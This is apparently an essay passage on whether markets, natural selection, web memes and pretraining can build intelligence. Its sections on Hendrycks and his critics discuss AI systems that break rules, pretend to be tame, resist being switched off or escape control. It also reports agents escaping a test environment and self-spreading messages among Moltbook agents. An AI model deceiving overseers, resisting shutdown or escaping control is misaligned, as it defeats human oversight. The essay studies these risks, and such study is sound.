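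Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh think that researchers abandoned markets too early. In Baum's design, one program at a time owns the whole puzzle, whereas Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose a "wide market" in which programs own separate goods, as a mine owns ore and a mill owns steel. Many programs can then work in parallel, and none has to value the whole world. A program that turns one unit of ore into three units of steel, each worth 4, should pay up to 12 for another unit of ore. Backpropagation does the same multiplication when it passes an error back through a network.

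The paper also proves that a market can carry out the same calculation as a neural network. But in the proof, only agents that already have the network's parameters start with money. The proof therefore shows that a market could contain a trained network, not that trading would ever find one. The paper proposes these designs without testing them.

*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) revived Baum's auctions with a language model in place of random mutation. All the agents run on the same model, whose parameters never change, and differ only in their written instructions. Rich agents produce offspring with slightly different instructions. When an agent goes bankrupt, the model writes a replacement meant to correct the bankrupt agent's mistakes.

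Agents that could each write only short passages solved 15.9% of a set of mathematics problems before training. After training, the average run solved 43.9% and the best run 57%. The same model working alone, without the length limit, solved 51.9%, so the market had an advantage only in its best run.

On questions about company finances, the full system averaged 52.5%, compared with 45% for a single agent with all the tools. Without auctions it averaged 48%, but without the corrected replacements for bankrupt agents it fell to 26%. This suggests the language model's ability to learn from failures mattered more than the auctions. As with AlphaEvolve, most of that ability came from earlier training by gradient descent. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that changing only the instructions may limit what such a market can learn.

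### Markets whose traders learn nothing

A market can also work well even if its members never improve. In a 1993 experiment, the economists Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder replaced human traders with programs that named prices at random and remembered nothing, so they were no better at trading at the end than at the start. Each buyer had a maximum value for the goods, each seller had a cost, and the only restriction was that no program could trade at a loss. These "zero-intelligence" traders achieved nearly all the possible gains from trade, about as much as people did under the same rules. The most valuable trades tend to happen because a buyer who values the goods highly can make bids that others can't, and a seller with low costs can accept prices that others can't.

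Some markets for AI also allocate work among models without changing the models themselves. In one experiment in *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (2026), 110 language models compete in an auction to answer queries. The right model still gets the work when they all bid less than an answer is worth, provided they underbid by similar amounts. A good auction improves the average answer by sending each question to a suitable model.

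Selection over many rounds can also sort existing agents by quality without creating better ones. *Holos* (2026) simulates a market with excellent, mediocre and malicious agents. Over 1,000 rounds, the agents that were already excellent when they entered the market take over most of the work.

*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) shows mathematically how much this kind of sorting depends on what is already in the population. In its model, each individual chooses one of two actions, and only those whose choice suits that generation's conditions reproduce. Suppose one action succeeds in 70% of generations and the other in 30%. The family line that grows fastest is one in which 70% of members choose the more reliable action. A line in which everyone chose that action would die out the first time it failed.

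A line that splits evenly grows about 8% more slowly per generation than the best one. If the best line starts as one individual in a million, and all the others split evenly, it takes about 170 generations to make up half the population. If it starts as one in a trillion, it takes about 340. If it doesn't exist, selection can never produce it. Individuals who learn and pass on what they learn don't have to wait for a rare ancestor. Those who also generate and test several variants of themselves improve faster still, but even in the most favourable case, the gain grows only with the logarithm of the number of variants.

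### Do AI models evolve?

Commercial AI models compete for users, and they meet the condition of exact copying better than any organism. A model's weights (its parameters) are stored in a computer file, which anyone who has it can copy without error. But most leading companies keep their models' weights secret, so outsiders can make modified descendants only of models whose weights are public.

Those models have many descendants. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public collection. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026) counts about 3 million recorded links between parents and offspring in the same data. Some offspring are made by fine-tuning, which means training the parent further on new material. Others are mergers of several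 models, or compressed versions that store the parent's weights less precisely.

Models therefore vary a lot, but not at random. Laufer and colleagues found that two models fine-tuned from the same parent usually resemble each other more than they resemble the parent. Random changes would make siblings less alike than parent and child, because two sets of changes separate siblings and only one separates a child from its parent. Developers must therefore be making similar changes. For example, descendants tend to support fewer languages and have shorter documentation. Such trends can result from biased copying, as with the songs that grew simpler because singers forgot details, so they don't show that models with these traits leave more offspring. The study compared the models' labels and documentation rather than their weights, so it doesn't show how much of a parent's ability its offspring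 keep.

These families are also young. One that began with an IBM language model has 147 members but spans only five generations. Of the original model's eighteen direct offspring, only two have offspring of their own. A new model trained from scratch inherits no weights, only the methods, code and data that developers chose to reuse.

Users, benchmarks and developers select different models. The most downloaded model on Hugging Face detects explicit images, while the one with the most models built directly from it is the image generator FLUX.1-dev. Cumulative selection depends on which models people build on. Benchmark scores influence that choice, but they can measure the wrong thing. Lo and Zhao prove that when a system searches for improvements using a mistaken measure, testing more variants only takes it to the wrong behaviour faster, while its measured performance keeps rising.

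Developers have the most control because they decide which models get computing power. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) assumes that, at least at first, they would still decide this even if AI systems designed their own successors, and so would determine which successors multiplied.

### Wild or domesticated

Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that this competition is natural selection and will favour selfish AI systems. Hendrycks uses the biologist Richard Lewontin's version of the basic conditions, which are variation, heredity and differences in reproduction, and AI models meet all three. A system is "selfish" in this sense if its behaviour helps it to spread at the expense of others, including people, whether or not it intends harm.

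The argument depends on competition between the companies and governments that use AI. Hendrycks expects them to hand more decisions to AI because it is cheaper and faster than people, and to reduce oversight when nothing seems to go wrong. Some will forbid their agents to break the law, while others will only tell them not to get caught. An agent free to break the law has more options, so it will generally do better, and competitors will copy it. Systems that only appear useful, or that make themselves hard to switch off, may spread for similar reasons.

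Lewontin's conditions are a weak guide to how much selection will achieve. Improvements accumulate only when copying is faithful, but Hendrycks counts any resemblance between one generation and the next as enough for inheritance. Hendrycks also expects AI generations to pass in minutes, which is plausible for programs that edit their own code but not for models that take months to train.

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine* that it matters who does the selecting. Dogs also meet Lewontin's conditions, yet many breeds are meek and obedient because breeders stopped aggressive animals from reproducing. Blind selection in the wild tends to produce selfish animals, whereas people can select for the traits they want. Developers still decide which AI systems to build, copy and withdraw, so Boudry and Friederich regard today's systems as domesticated.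 They add that domesticated systems aren't necessarily safe, since people have also bred fighting dogs and armies may want dangerous AI.

Boudry and Friederich also argue that competition between companies doesn't have to make a technology more dangerous. Flying has become much safer even though airlines compete fiercely, because passengers care about safety and regulators enforce it. They admit that AI is harder to regulate, because it has far more uses than an aircraft and its designers understand less about how it works. But breeders were able to select for tameness without understanding genetics.

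A clever model might pretend to be tame so that its developers keep it. Boudry and Friederich answer that a model would need selfish aims before it had any reason to pretend, so selection can't have given it those aims. This is a good answer to Hendrycks, but it is less reassuring about AI in general, because if training produced such aims in some other way, developers might keep selecting the models that hid them best.

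A 2026 *PNAS* paper by Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry makes a stronger objection to the comparison with breeding. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* summarises it. Breeders selected cows for milk and wheat for grain, which didn't make either harder to control, but developers select AI for intelligence, which also helps it deceive people and escape. Imperfect control makes this worse because systems that escape it keep multiplying, like bacteria that survive an antibiotic.

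Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, replies that a deceptive language model gains no evolutionary advantage, because its future copies don't depend on whether it deceives anyone. Boudry adopts the researcher Eric Drexler's point that AI development selects parameters and training methods, not whole systems struggling to survive. One reader of the essay objects that agents running on OpenAI's models had recently broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. That is evidence that developers can lose control of a system, but escaped systems would begin to evolve in the wild only if they kept copying themselves and the copies differed in ways that affected how well they spread.

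Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) point out in *Reply to Boudry* that Boudry agrees uncontrolled evolution would be a serious threat and disputes only how close it is. Boudry also supports their proposal to ban the release of AI agents that can copy themselves. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to have a measurable test for when a system has moved from the breeder's control into an open ecosystem.

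Hendrycks could be right that selection among AI models favors selfishness even if it creates no intelligence, because selection can change the models' character long before it could make them intelligent. If one model in a thousand is willing to break rules, about ten bits of selection are enough to make such models the norm. Building a new mental ability takes far more information, which at present comes from training.

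### General intelligence from trade

Even if competition doesn't make individual models more intelligent, trade might combine them into a more intelligent system. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues call this possibility "patchwork AGI". For example, an agent that can't produce a financial report alone could get a second agent to find the company's filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to analyse them, then write up the results itself. If enough agents with different skills could find and pay one another, the network might be able to do any task that people can. The proposal builds on *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), which discusses how AI agents working for different people could pay each other for resources and services.

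Tomašev and colleagues argue that customers will often prefer a cheaper specialist because the most capable model costs too much for most tasks. *Economy of Minds* offers some support. Qi and colleagues started with a market of single-tool specialists and added an agent that could use every tool. This generalist multiplied briefly and then shrank back to a single agent, while some of the specialists kept multiplying. But all the agents ran on the same general-purpose model, so they differed in their tools and instructions, not in their basic intelligence.

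Tomašev and colleagues would identify a patchwork AGI by looking for a network that regularly solves problems none of its members can solve alone, across a wide enough range of subjects. This test is sensible because it excludes networks that only pass each question to a member that could already answer it. They accept that the idea becomes almost trivial if people in the network supply the missing abilities, and calling a corporation intelligent raises the same difficulty. They would still count a network as a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if it set its own goals and hired people only for narrow tasks.

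The case for a patchwork of narrow models has weakened as individual models have improved. In 2025, Tomašev and colleagues wrote that most models managed software tasks of less than three hours. METR now reports that public models manage tasks of up to 27 hours. A single model may therefore become general before any network of narrow ones does.

Experiments with AI marketplaces show that trade doesn't reliably reward ability. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Hofman, Lucier and colleagues (2025) had AI assistants shop for customers and deal with agents representing businesses. The best models made nearly ideal purchases when the search system worked perfectly, but did much worse as the market grew. All the models tended to accept the first offer they received. This made a fast response 10 to 30 times as valuable as a better product, so selection in such a market would produce faster sellers rather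 than more intelligent ones.

*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) examines markets in which the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs, as a mechanic often does. A single seller got a much larger share of the trade than in similar experiments with people, and prices were usually lower. Whether the AI sellers cheated depended mostly on the goal they had been given. They cheated almost always under some goals and almost never under others, whereas people fell in between.

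*The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) finds that ability does matter in direct negotiation, where people with less capable agents lose money to people with more capable ones. If the losers then switched to the stronger agents, those agents would spread, but this would again be sorting, because training had already made them stronger.

The most impressive recent result from a large group of agents came from cooperation rather than a market. In September 2026, as Lo and Zhao describe, OpenAI used about 10,000 agents at once to prove that the equations of fluid flow can break down when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The agents tried different approaches, shared what they found and built on the most promising results. They reached the solution in about 88 hours and spent another 17 checking it by computer. Cumulative selection also keeps and improves partial successes, but the agents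 did this without prices or bankruptcy, and they could already do advanced mathematics when they started.

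## Web content as a population under selection

Web content passes several of the tests for cumulative selection that firms fail. A post or a picture can be copied as exactly as a file of model weights, and anyone with a phone can do it. A computer can make thousands of copies in seconds, people add new variants all the time, and most of these soon disappear from view. If people copied a post once a day, it would go through the 768 generations of the earlier gene example in about two years. Firms that reproduce every 11 years would need more than 8,000 years.

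A meme is an item of culture that spreads by copying. Dawkins coined the word in 1976 for such things as tunes, catch-phrases and ways of making pots. The captioned pictures people now call memes are one kind. It is still uncertain whether this copying accumulates anything, and if so, what.

### From memes to a global brain

In *Memes on the Net*, published on Principia Cybernetica Web in 1997, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen argued that computer networks improve all three properties a successful replicator needs. Digital copies don't degrade (fidelity), a computer can produce them in huge numbers (fecundity), and storage can keep them indefinitely (longevity). A paper chain letter picks up errors as people photocopy and retype it, and the cost limits each sender to about 20 copies. An email chain letter can reach thousands of people without errors. But every other message gained the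 same advantages, so competition for readers' attention increased, and Heylighen thought chain letters were unlikely to win.

A web page usually stays on one server while readers create links to it. Heylighen counts each link as a "virtual copy", because following it produces a temporary real copy on the reader's screen. A page's success is the number of links to it. Pages with many links attract more readers, who add more links. Heylighen expected this feedback to produce a shared world culture, at least for things like standards, where the alternatives are equally good. The whole network would work as a "global brain" for humanity, storing its experiences and learning from them. Goertzel (2002), in *World Wide Brain*, goes further and expects the Internet to become a global Web mind that surpasses human abilities.

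Links are a poor substitute for the connections in a brain. Training a neural network strengthens connections that lead to better answers, whereas a link shows only that somebody wanted to point to a page. Heylighen notes that competitors may link to each other only to tell readers not to believe the other side, yet such a link still adds to the page's link count. People also do nearly all the reading, judging and writing, so a global brain of this kind would be intelligent mainly through its members, as a corporation is.

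In the 2010 essay *Temes*, Blackmore imagined a web that depends less on people. Genes were the first replicator, meaning information that gets copied, and memes were the second. Blackmore proposed a third, "temes", which is digital information that machines copy, vary and select. Search engines were an early example, because an algorithm chooses a new combination of pages for each query. Blackmore accepted that people still did most of the varying and selecting, and told a reader that the crucial step would come when artificial systems followed ideas from site to site for their own purposes.

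Machines now write and rank a great deal of content, so the idea that they could do the copying is less speculative than it was. But knowing that machines do the copying is little help in predicting what kind of content it favours. If machines pass on whatever gets passed on most, they will favour content that spreads well, whether or not it is good at anything else.

### Copying or rebuilding

The anthropologist Dan Sperber doubts that culture consists of copies. Blackmore describes his example of two drawings, a random scribble and a slightly crooked five-pointed star. If each person in a chain redraws the previous person's scribble, it looks less and less like the original. The star stays a star because everyone knows what one looks like and draws that. Sperber argues that most culture resembles the star, in that people rebuild it from what they already know, so it isn't a replicator.

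Dawkins replies that this kind of correction makes copying more reliable. Learning an alphabet, for example, lets people reproduce a text exactly even if their handwriting differs. The philosopher Maarten Boudry distinguishes messages that only trigger something the receiver already had in mind from messages that the receiver uses existing knowledge to decode into something new. He counts the second kind as real copying, however complicated the decoding is.

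The dispute matters here because it concerns where improvements come from. If ten people redraw a crooked star in turn and it ends up neat, selection among drawings has contributed nothing. The people made it neater, and that change belongs to the transmission term in Price's equation, as does the forgetting that simplified the songs in Nettle's simulation.

Sperber's objection applies when somebody looks at a picture and makes a new version, but not when they share the file, because the shared file is identical to the original. Web content can therefore be copied almost perfectly, but much of its variation comes from people, who add their own knowledge and intentions.

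### What copied Facebook posts accumulated

Before Facebook had a "Share" button, people spread a post by copying its text into a post of their own, and they often changed it. Adamic, Lento and colleagues (2014), in *Information Evolution in Social Networks*, used posts from this period to measure how memes change. They traced more than 460 million copies of 4,087 memes between April 2009 and October 2011. They estimated which version each post came from by comparing it with earlier posts by the same person's friends.

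One meme began "No one should die because they cannot afford health care" and asked readers who agreed to post it for the rest of the day. The most common early version had over 470,000 exact copies. Some people changed "the rest of the day" to "the next 24 hours", and later copies of their versions kept the change, so the posts inherited their wording.

About 11% of the copies of this meme contained a new change. At that rate, the exact wording has a 31% chance of surviving ten rounds of copying. By the figures used earlier, a gene of 1,000 bases changes about once in 100,000 generations, so the meme changed about 11,000 times as often. This comparison exaggerates how fragile the message was, because many edits only added or removed text at the start or end. Across the memes in the study, a four-word phrase from the middle of the most popular version appeared in 70% of the other versions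 on average.

Adamic and colleagues then tested whether some versions were better at spreading by comparing the data with the Yule process, a simple model in which every existing copy is equally likely to be copied next. Occasionally a copy contains a change and starts a new version. No version has any built-in advantage, but those with an early lead have more copies to spread from. When changes are rare, the model predicts that about one version in ten reaches 10 copies and one in a thousand reaches 1,000. Popularity followed this kind of pattern in 121 of the 123 largest memes. The most popular versions also kept producing altered copies as often as others did, so the memes never settled on a best wording.

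Most changes therefore seem to have made little difference to how well a post spread, with some exceptions. Versions with phrases such as "copy and paste this" averaged more copies than versions of the same meme without them. So did versions with a taunt such as "95% of you won't copy this, but the 5% who care will", which averaged 11 copies, compared with 7 for all versions. The taunt appeared in 144 different memes. In 102 of these, the person who added it had already used it in another meme or had a friend who had, so people were probably carrying it from one meme to another, much as bacteria pass on genes for antibiotic resistance.

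Posts also adapted to their audiences. On a scale from −2 (very liberal) to +2 (very conservative), the people who posted the original health care message averaged −0.87. A version that said no one should die because the government is involved in health care drew people who averaged +0.88, and jokes about not being able to afford beer or wine appealed to both sides. This is adaptation in the biological sense, and it supports Heylighen's caveat that beliefs would converge less than standards.

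These posts mostly accumulated better ways of getting people to copy them. Nothing in the process favoured accuracy. Different versions of one alert about an abducted child gave the same car and number plate but placed the kidnapping in Kentucky, Canada or "Washington", and some named several places at once.

*The Effects of Evolutionary Adaptations on Spreading Processes in Complex Networks* (2018) points out that the Share button has since made copying and pasting unnecessary. Sharing removes the copying errors and, with them, the variation. A million shares of a post are identical copies, so selection among them can't improve anything. As with restaurants that follow one template, improvement has to come from people who make new versions on purpose. *Entropy and complexity unveil the landscape of memes evolution* studies one common way people do this, by editing a template image or putting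 new text over it.

### Popularity without quality

A few posts reach millions of people while most reach almost nobody. Under Price's equation, this difference in success is selection only if success correlates with some trait, and large differences can arise without any such correlation. If the best post in a million were the one that spread, a single round would supply 20 bits, more than a century of firms' exits at 10% a year.

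*Whether tweets live or die depends more on network, competition for attention* (2012), a release from Indiana University, describes a study by Lilian Weng and colleagues. They analysed 120 million retweets, which came from 12.5 million Twitter users and contained 1.3 million hashtags, and built a model of how memes compete. Each simulated user keeps a list of recent posts, passes some on to followers and forgets them after a limited time. The simulated memes have no content, so none is better than another. A few still become very popular while most soon disappear, in patterns similar to those on Twitter. When the researchers removed either the structure of the network or the limit on attention, the model no longer matched the data.

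*Competition-induced criticality in a model of meme popularity* (Gleeson, Ward and colleagues, 2013) simplifies the model enough to show why this happens. Each user has a screen with room for one meme. At every step, the model picks a user at random. With a small probability, that user invents a new meme and sends it to their followers. Otherwise, they resend the meme on their screen. Either way, the meme they send replaces whatever was on their followers' screens.

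Once every screen is full, a meme can gain a screen only if another meme loses one. No meme has an advantage, so the average meme gains screens as fast as it loses them. Whether a particular meme grows or dies depends on luck, and a few memes stay lucky for a very long time. If new memes are extremely rare, the share of memes that people send at least n times falls only with the square root of n, so making n 100 times larger makes the share 10 times smaller. If there are only two memes and no new ones appear, one of them eventually fills every screen by chance.

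Luck on this scale would weaken selection even if quality did matter. If the formula of Boenkost and colleagues holds for posts, a variance of 100 in the number of copies would give a post with a 3% advantage a 0.06% chance of taking over, instead of 6%.

These models don't show that all posts are equally appealing. The Journalist's Resource notes that Weng and colleagues claim only that differences in appeal aren't needed to explain the overall pattern. In the Facebook data, certain phrases helped posts to spread, yet the popularity figures still fit a model without selection. Popularity alone therefore can't establish how strong selection is.

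Some sites may select much more strongly. Kruup, in *Online culture in an evolutionary pressure cooker*, compares the anonymous message board 4chan to a petri dish in which researchers force bacteria to evolve antibiotic resistance. Kruup argues that the site's design put extreme pressure on memes while encouraging people to vary and pass them on, so the memes that survived would be especially good at capturing attention and influencing behaviour. Kruup offers this as a proposal for research, without data. Even if it is right, stronger selection for attention would produce more attention-grabbing memes, not more intelligent ones.

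### Code that had to work

Copying on the web can also build ability. Between 1998 and 2012 the software company MathWorks ran programming contests in which entrants could copy each other's code. Miu, Gulley and colleagues (2018) analysed 19 of these contests, with 47,967 entries in total, in *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests*. Each contest lasted a week and set a problem too hard to solve exactly in that time, so entrants could always improve on the best approximate answer. The score depended mainly on the quality of the answers and the program's speed, with a penalty for complicated code. The winner gained a reputation and perhaps a T-shirt. The site published each program with its score, although in later contests this began only on the third day.

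On average, the best program in a contest scored 40 times better than the first entry. About 6% of entries beat the current leader, and half of all entries were nearly identical to it. Among the entries that took the lead, small changes outnumbered radically new solutions by 16 to 1. Radically new solutions usually failed, but the few that took the lead improved the score about ten times as much as successful small changes.

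Contestants also built on and combined one another's work, which is cumulative selection with something like recombination. An average entry copied directly from about three earlier entries, but these had copied from others, so it contained lines that had first appeared in 49 different entries. Successful entries included code from 19 people on average.

Selection nevertheless supplied little of the information in the programs. About 126 entries per contest took the lead, roughly one in 17 of those submitted. Choosing one in 17 supplies about 4 bits, so 126 such choices supply about 500 bits, or some 65 characters of text, while the average entry was about 450 lines long. Nearly everything in it came from programmers who understood the problem, and selection mainly helped them choose which version to work on next. A follow-up paper, *Flexible learning, rather than inveterate innovation or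 copying, drives cumulative knowledge gain* (Miu, Gulley and colleagues, 2020), finds that most of the progress came from people who mixed copying with inventing. It also finds that prestige played a key part in passing on information, so the score was not the only influence.

Entries in the contests became more alike as everyone worked on the leading program, so a promising idea could die out because its first version didn't score well enough. Each contest also improved performance only on the one problem its organisers had chosen, since nobody was rewarded for writing a program that could do something else.

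The Facebook memes had nearly 10,000 times as many copies as the contests had entries. In both cases volunteers copied text over the Internet and made mostly small changes, so the amount of copying can't explain the large difference in results. The difference came from selection, because programs were copied more if they solved the problem better, while posts were copied more if people felt like reposting them. With a reliable test of ability, a few thousand entries in a week were enough for clear progress. The memes had no such test, and over hundreds of millions of copies they only became more likely to be reposted.

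### The spamularity

In some competitions for attention, intelligence might be an advantage. In December 2010 the science fiction writer Charles Stross argued that artificial intelligence, if it was possible, would first emerge from spam. Language Log's *The case of the missing spamularity* quotes the argument at length. Spammers write software that disguises advertisements as personal messages, and other programmers write filters that try to tell people from machines. Each side's improvements put pressure on the other, which Stross compared to predators and prey evolving in response to each other. He predicted that this would eventually lead to the "Spamularity", in which most conversation online comes from advertising programs that pretend to be human.

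This avoids the main weakness of the Facebook example. If a message must pass as human to reach its reader, selection for reaching readers is also selection for human-like language. The filters also keep improving, which raises the standard a message must meet.

The linguist Mark Liberman replied on Language Log the next day that spam wasn't improving. Some of the comments sent to the site came from a program that replaced words with rough synonyms, turning an excellent blog post into a "fantabulous journal billet". He would have given the program a C, out of pity, if a student had submitted it 20 years earlier. He suspected that spammers profited much more from the number of messages than from their quality.

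Sending more messages could be more profitable than writing better ones. Suppose the same money pays for a million crude messages or a thousand carefully written ones. The careful messages are worth sending only if each is more than a thousand times as likely to succeed. Readers of the post made the same point with biology, noting that an arms race doesn't have to make either side cleverer and that many fish survive by laying so many eggs that a few always escape. One reader added that filters looked mostly for things like disguised web addresses and huge numbers of identical messages, so better English would not have helped much.

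Another reader, Barry, pointed out that people were inventing the improvements on both sides. For spam to produce artificial intelligence, a system would have to invent new techniques by itself, and Barry expected AI researchers to solve that problem before spammers did.

Barry was right. Fluent machine-written text came from laboratories that trained language models, not from the contest between spammers and filters, and spammers adopted it afterwards. Stross foresaw that programs would flood the web with writing that could pass as human, and, as one reader noted in his defence, he had not claimed that AI had already emerged. Liberman's economic explanation also fits the later events. Once a language model could write a convincing message for almost nothing, spammers no longer had to choose between quality and quantity.

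### Posts copied among AI agents

Since January 2026, people have been able to observe something close to Blackmore's third replicator on Moltbook, a discussion site similar to Reddit. AI agents write the posts, comment on them and upvote them, while people mostly watch. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports over two million registered agents. People still set up the agents, but machines do much of the copying, varying and selecting.

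The early results don't look like the growth of a mind. Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, examined the site's first three and a half days, in which 6,159 agents wrote about 129,000 posts and comments. Of these messages, 34.1% were exact duplicates. The most common message, a complaint about drowning in text, had 2,623 copies, and several others advertised cryptocurrencies. By Holtz's counts, the seven most common made up about 7.5% of all messages, although the paper gives 16.1%.

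Near-duplicates were rare, so agents either repeated a message word for word or wrote something quite different. Selection needs variation, which exact copies lack. Agents also seldom built on one another's comments, 93.5% of which received no reply. Some of the repetition may have come from scripted advertising rather than from agents copying what they had read.

Votes influence what agents write. *MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 Moltbook agents for a month and found that they posted more after receiving many upvotes. Their later posts also moved further from the personality in their descriptions. The agents responded to their audience, but that doesn't mean they got better at anything else.

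When agents put a message into their own words, they vary it a lot but lose the content. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas that spread because each agent that adopts them passes them on. They used a language model to vary the messages and kept those that spread best. In one chain of agents, the claim that AI systems depended on American technology turned, several agents later, into the claim that they depended on a common type of processor and operating system. A message about AI rights lost its position on rights and kept only the practice of taking the next agent seriously.

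This is much like Sperber's star. Each agent rebuilt the message from what it already knew and found acceptable, and in several chains the message spread just as well after losing its original point. Selection could preserve the content, but mainly by favouring messages that agents copied word for word.

Even spreading was difficult outside these simple set-ups. Papadopoulos and colleagues built a small imitation of Moltbook, where unrelated posts competed for attention and agents were more suspicious. There, the same method failed to produce a message that kept spreading. On the real site, they found several attempts to spread such messages but no evidence of great success. A short warning also made agents almost immune to them. They conclude that the risk is real but currently limited.

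Agents could instead copy something useful, such as a program or a set of instructions for a task. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) mentions EvoMap, a platform where agents can share strategies and inherit them from one another. If the agents tested each strategy on problems with checkable answers and passed on the ones that worked, the shared collection could improve as the MathWorks programs did. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, better tools raised an agent's performance while the language model inside it stayed the same. If the agents chose strategies by upvotes, the collection might become more popular without becoming more useful. In either case, the agents could read and use one another's strategies only because pretraining had taught them language.

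## Web text as training data

A language model can learn from a web page whether or not the page spreads. For example, it can learn how to fix a pump from a repair manual that nobody has shared. Pretraining uses the web as a store of what people have learned, some of which took many generations to work out, so pretraining doesn't depend on posts or pages evolving.

### Facts and procedures

A language model processes text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and training adjusts its parameters to make the token that came next more likely. Completing "The capital of Peru is" correctly requires a stored fact. A model could complete "417 + 386 =" by memorizing that sum, but there are 810,000 ways to add two three-digit numbers, and most of them rarely appear in print. A model that learns to add digit by digit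 and carry will get far more of them right.

A model also has too little room to memorise all its training text. In an October 2025 interview, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel says that Meta trained its Llama 3 models on 15 trillion tokens, and that the version with 70 billion parameters can store only about 0.07 bits per token. Karpathy calls what the model retains "a hazy recollection" of the documents. A procedure that covers many cases therefore makes better use of the limited space than a list of answers.

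Some of these procedures are ways of learning. Karpathy describes an experiment in which a network saw pairs of numbers that lay on a straight line and had to work out the line to predict the second number of a new pair. Researchers found signs that its layers were doing something like gradient descent. The network trained on number pairs, so the experiment shows that learning to predict can produce a learning procedure, but not that web text does so. However, language models do learn from examples in their input, and nobody programmed them to.

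### A substitute for evolution

In *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025), Karpathy calls pretraining "our crappy evolution". A zebra can run after its mother within an hour of birth, which it could never learn in that time by twitching its muscles at random. Evolution gave it a brain that already mostly works. AI developers can't rerun evolution, but they can train a network to imitate a huge number of documents, which gives it a starting point for learning by trial and error.

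Karpathy learned how much a head start matters from an early OpenAI project that tried to train agents to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse. Suppose a task takes ten correct clicks in a row and there are 100 places to click. An agent that clicks at random succeeds on average once in 10^20 attempts, so it almost never gets a reward to learn from. An agent that makes each click correctly 80% of the time succeeds in about 11% of attempts. Developers now train such agents on top of language models, which provide that head start.

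Patel objected that evolution supplies an algorithm for finding knowledge, whereas pretraining supplies the knowledge itself. The genomic bottleneck, the limit on how much information the genome can carry, supports this objection. At 16 bits per parameter, the Llama model takes up about 140 gigabytes, nearly 190 times what the human genome can hold. Pretraining therefore covers what a person gets from schooling as well as what they inherit.

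Karpathy answered that pretraining does two separate things: it fills the network with facts, and it builds general circuits for solving problems and learning from examples. He suspects the facts hinder models, because models rely on them too much and do badly on tasks unlike anything on the Internet. He would like to remove most of the facts and keep a "cognitive core". Doing so would make the comparison with evolution much closer, but it is a research goal, and it isn't clear how far problem-solving can be separated from knowledge.

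### Sutton's case for experience

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions, thinks imitation is the wrong place to start. In Patel's September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, he argues that a language model learns what a person would say, not what will happen in the world. An animal acts, sees the result and adjusts, but a model in conversation gets no such correction. Sutton holds that without a goal "there's no right thing to say". He also denies that animals learn by imitation in any basic way, and thinks anyone who understood a squirrel would be most of the way to understanding human intelligence.

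Sutton's objection also draws on the history of AI. His 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" argues that general methods that improve with more computation have repeatedly outperformed methods built on human knowledge. Language models are an awkward case because they use enormous amounts of both computation and human knowledge. In a later interview, Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton counts them as both an example of the lesson and a counterexample. Training on Internet text let developers use far more computation, but the Internet is finite, and he expects that to limit the models.

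Patel replied that a model can learn from imitation first and experience second, because one trained on a lot of text will get some answers right and can then learn from those successes. In a later episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, he compared human data to fossil fuels, which will run out but were not a dead end for civilisation. Sutton accepts that prior knowledge and learning do not conflict in principle, but he objects that researchers who start with human knowledge tend not to move beyond it.

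Sutton and Patel disagree less about mathematics. When Patel pointed out that a model had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Sutton replied that mathematics is different. A system can have the goal of finding a proof, he said, but it has to learn facts about the physical world from experience. Most of AI's greatest successes since then have been in mathematics and software, where a computer can check the result. These successes show that imitation followed by practice works very well when there is a clear test, as Sutton had partly conceded, but they are weaker evidence about tasks without one.

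### What each generation passes on

Human learning also builds on knowledge that earlier generations accumulated. In the same interview, Patel describes the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's example of hunting seals in the Arctic. A hunter has to find the seal, make the bait and prepare the meat so that it isn't poisonous, and nobody could work all of this out alone. In cumulative culture, people copy their elders, sometimes make a small change, and pass on what works. Sutton agrees but calls culture a small thing on top of trial-and-error learning.

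Cultural transmission has large effects, even if it is a small mechanism. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, estimates how much faster culture is than genetic evolution. A brain that updates twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation. In most species, nearly all of that learning disappears when the animal dies, and selection then makes one small change to the gene pool. If people pass on even one part in 10,000 of what they learn, culture gets about 120,000 updates for each genetic one, which Pope rounds to 100,000.

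The estimate assumes that a brain update is worth at least as much as a generation of selection. Pope thinks this is cautious because brains probably learn more efficiently than evolution, but nobody has measured this. If each update that survives is worth one bit, culture gains about 120,000 bits per generation. That is 120,000 times Worden's rough figure for genetic selection, but only 200 times the 600 bits in Hledík and colleagues' example. Most of what people learn is also already known, such as how to walk and talk, and so adds nothing to culture. Even so, one part in two million of what people learn would be enough to match the 600 bits, so culture probably evolves much faster than genes even if Pope's figure is far too high.

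Pope uses the estimate to explain why human abilities grew so suddenly. On this account, brains had been learning quickly all along, and progress sped up once people could pass on enough of what they learned. One objection is that other animals also pass on learning without genes, since their young watch and imitate their parents. If passing on more learning brings such a large advantage, it is odd that the ability to do so took so long to evolve.

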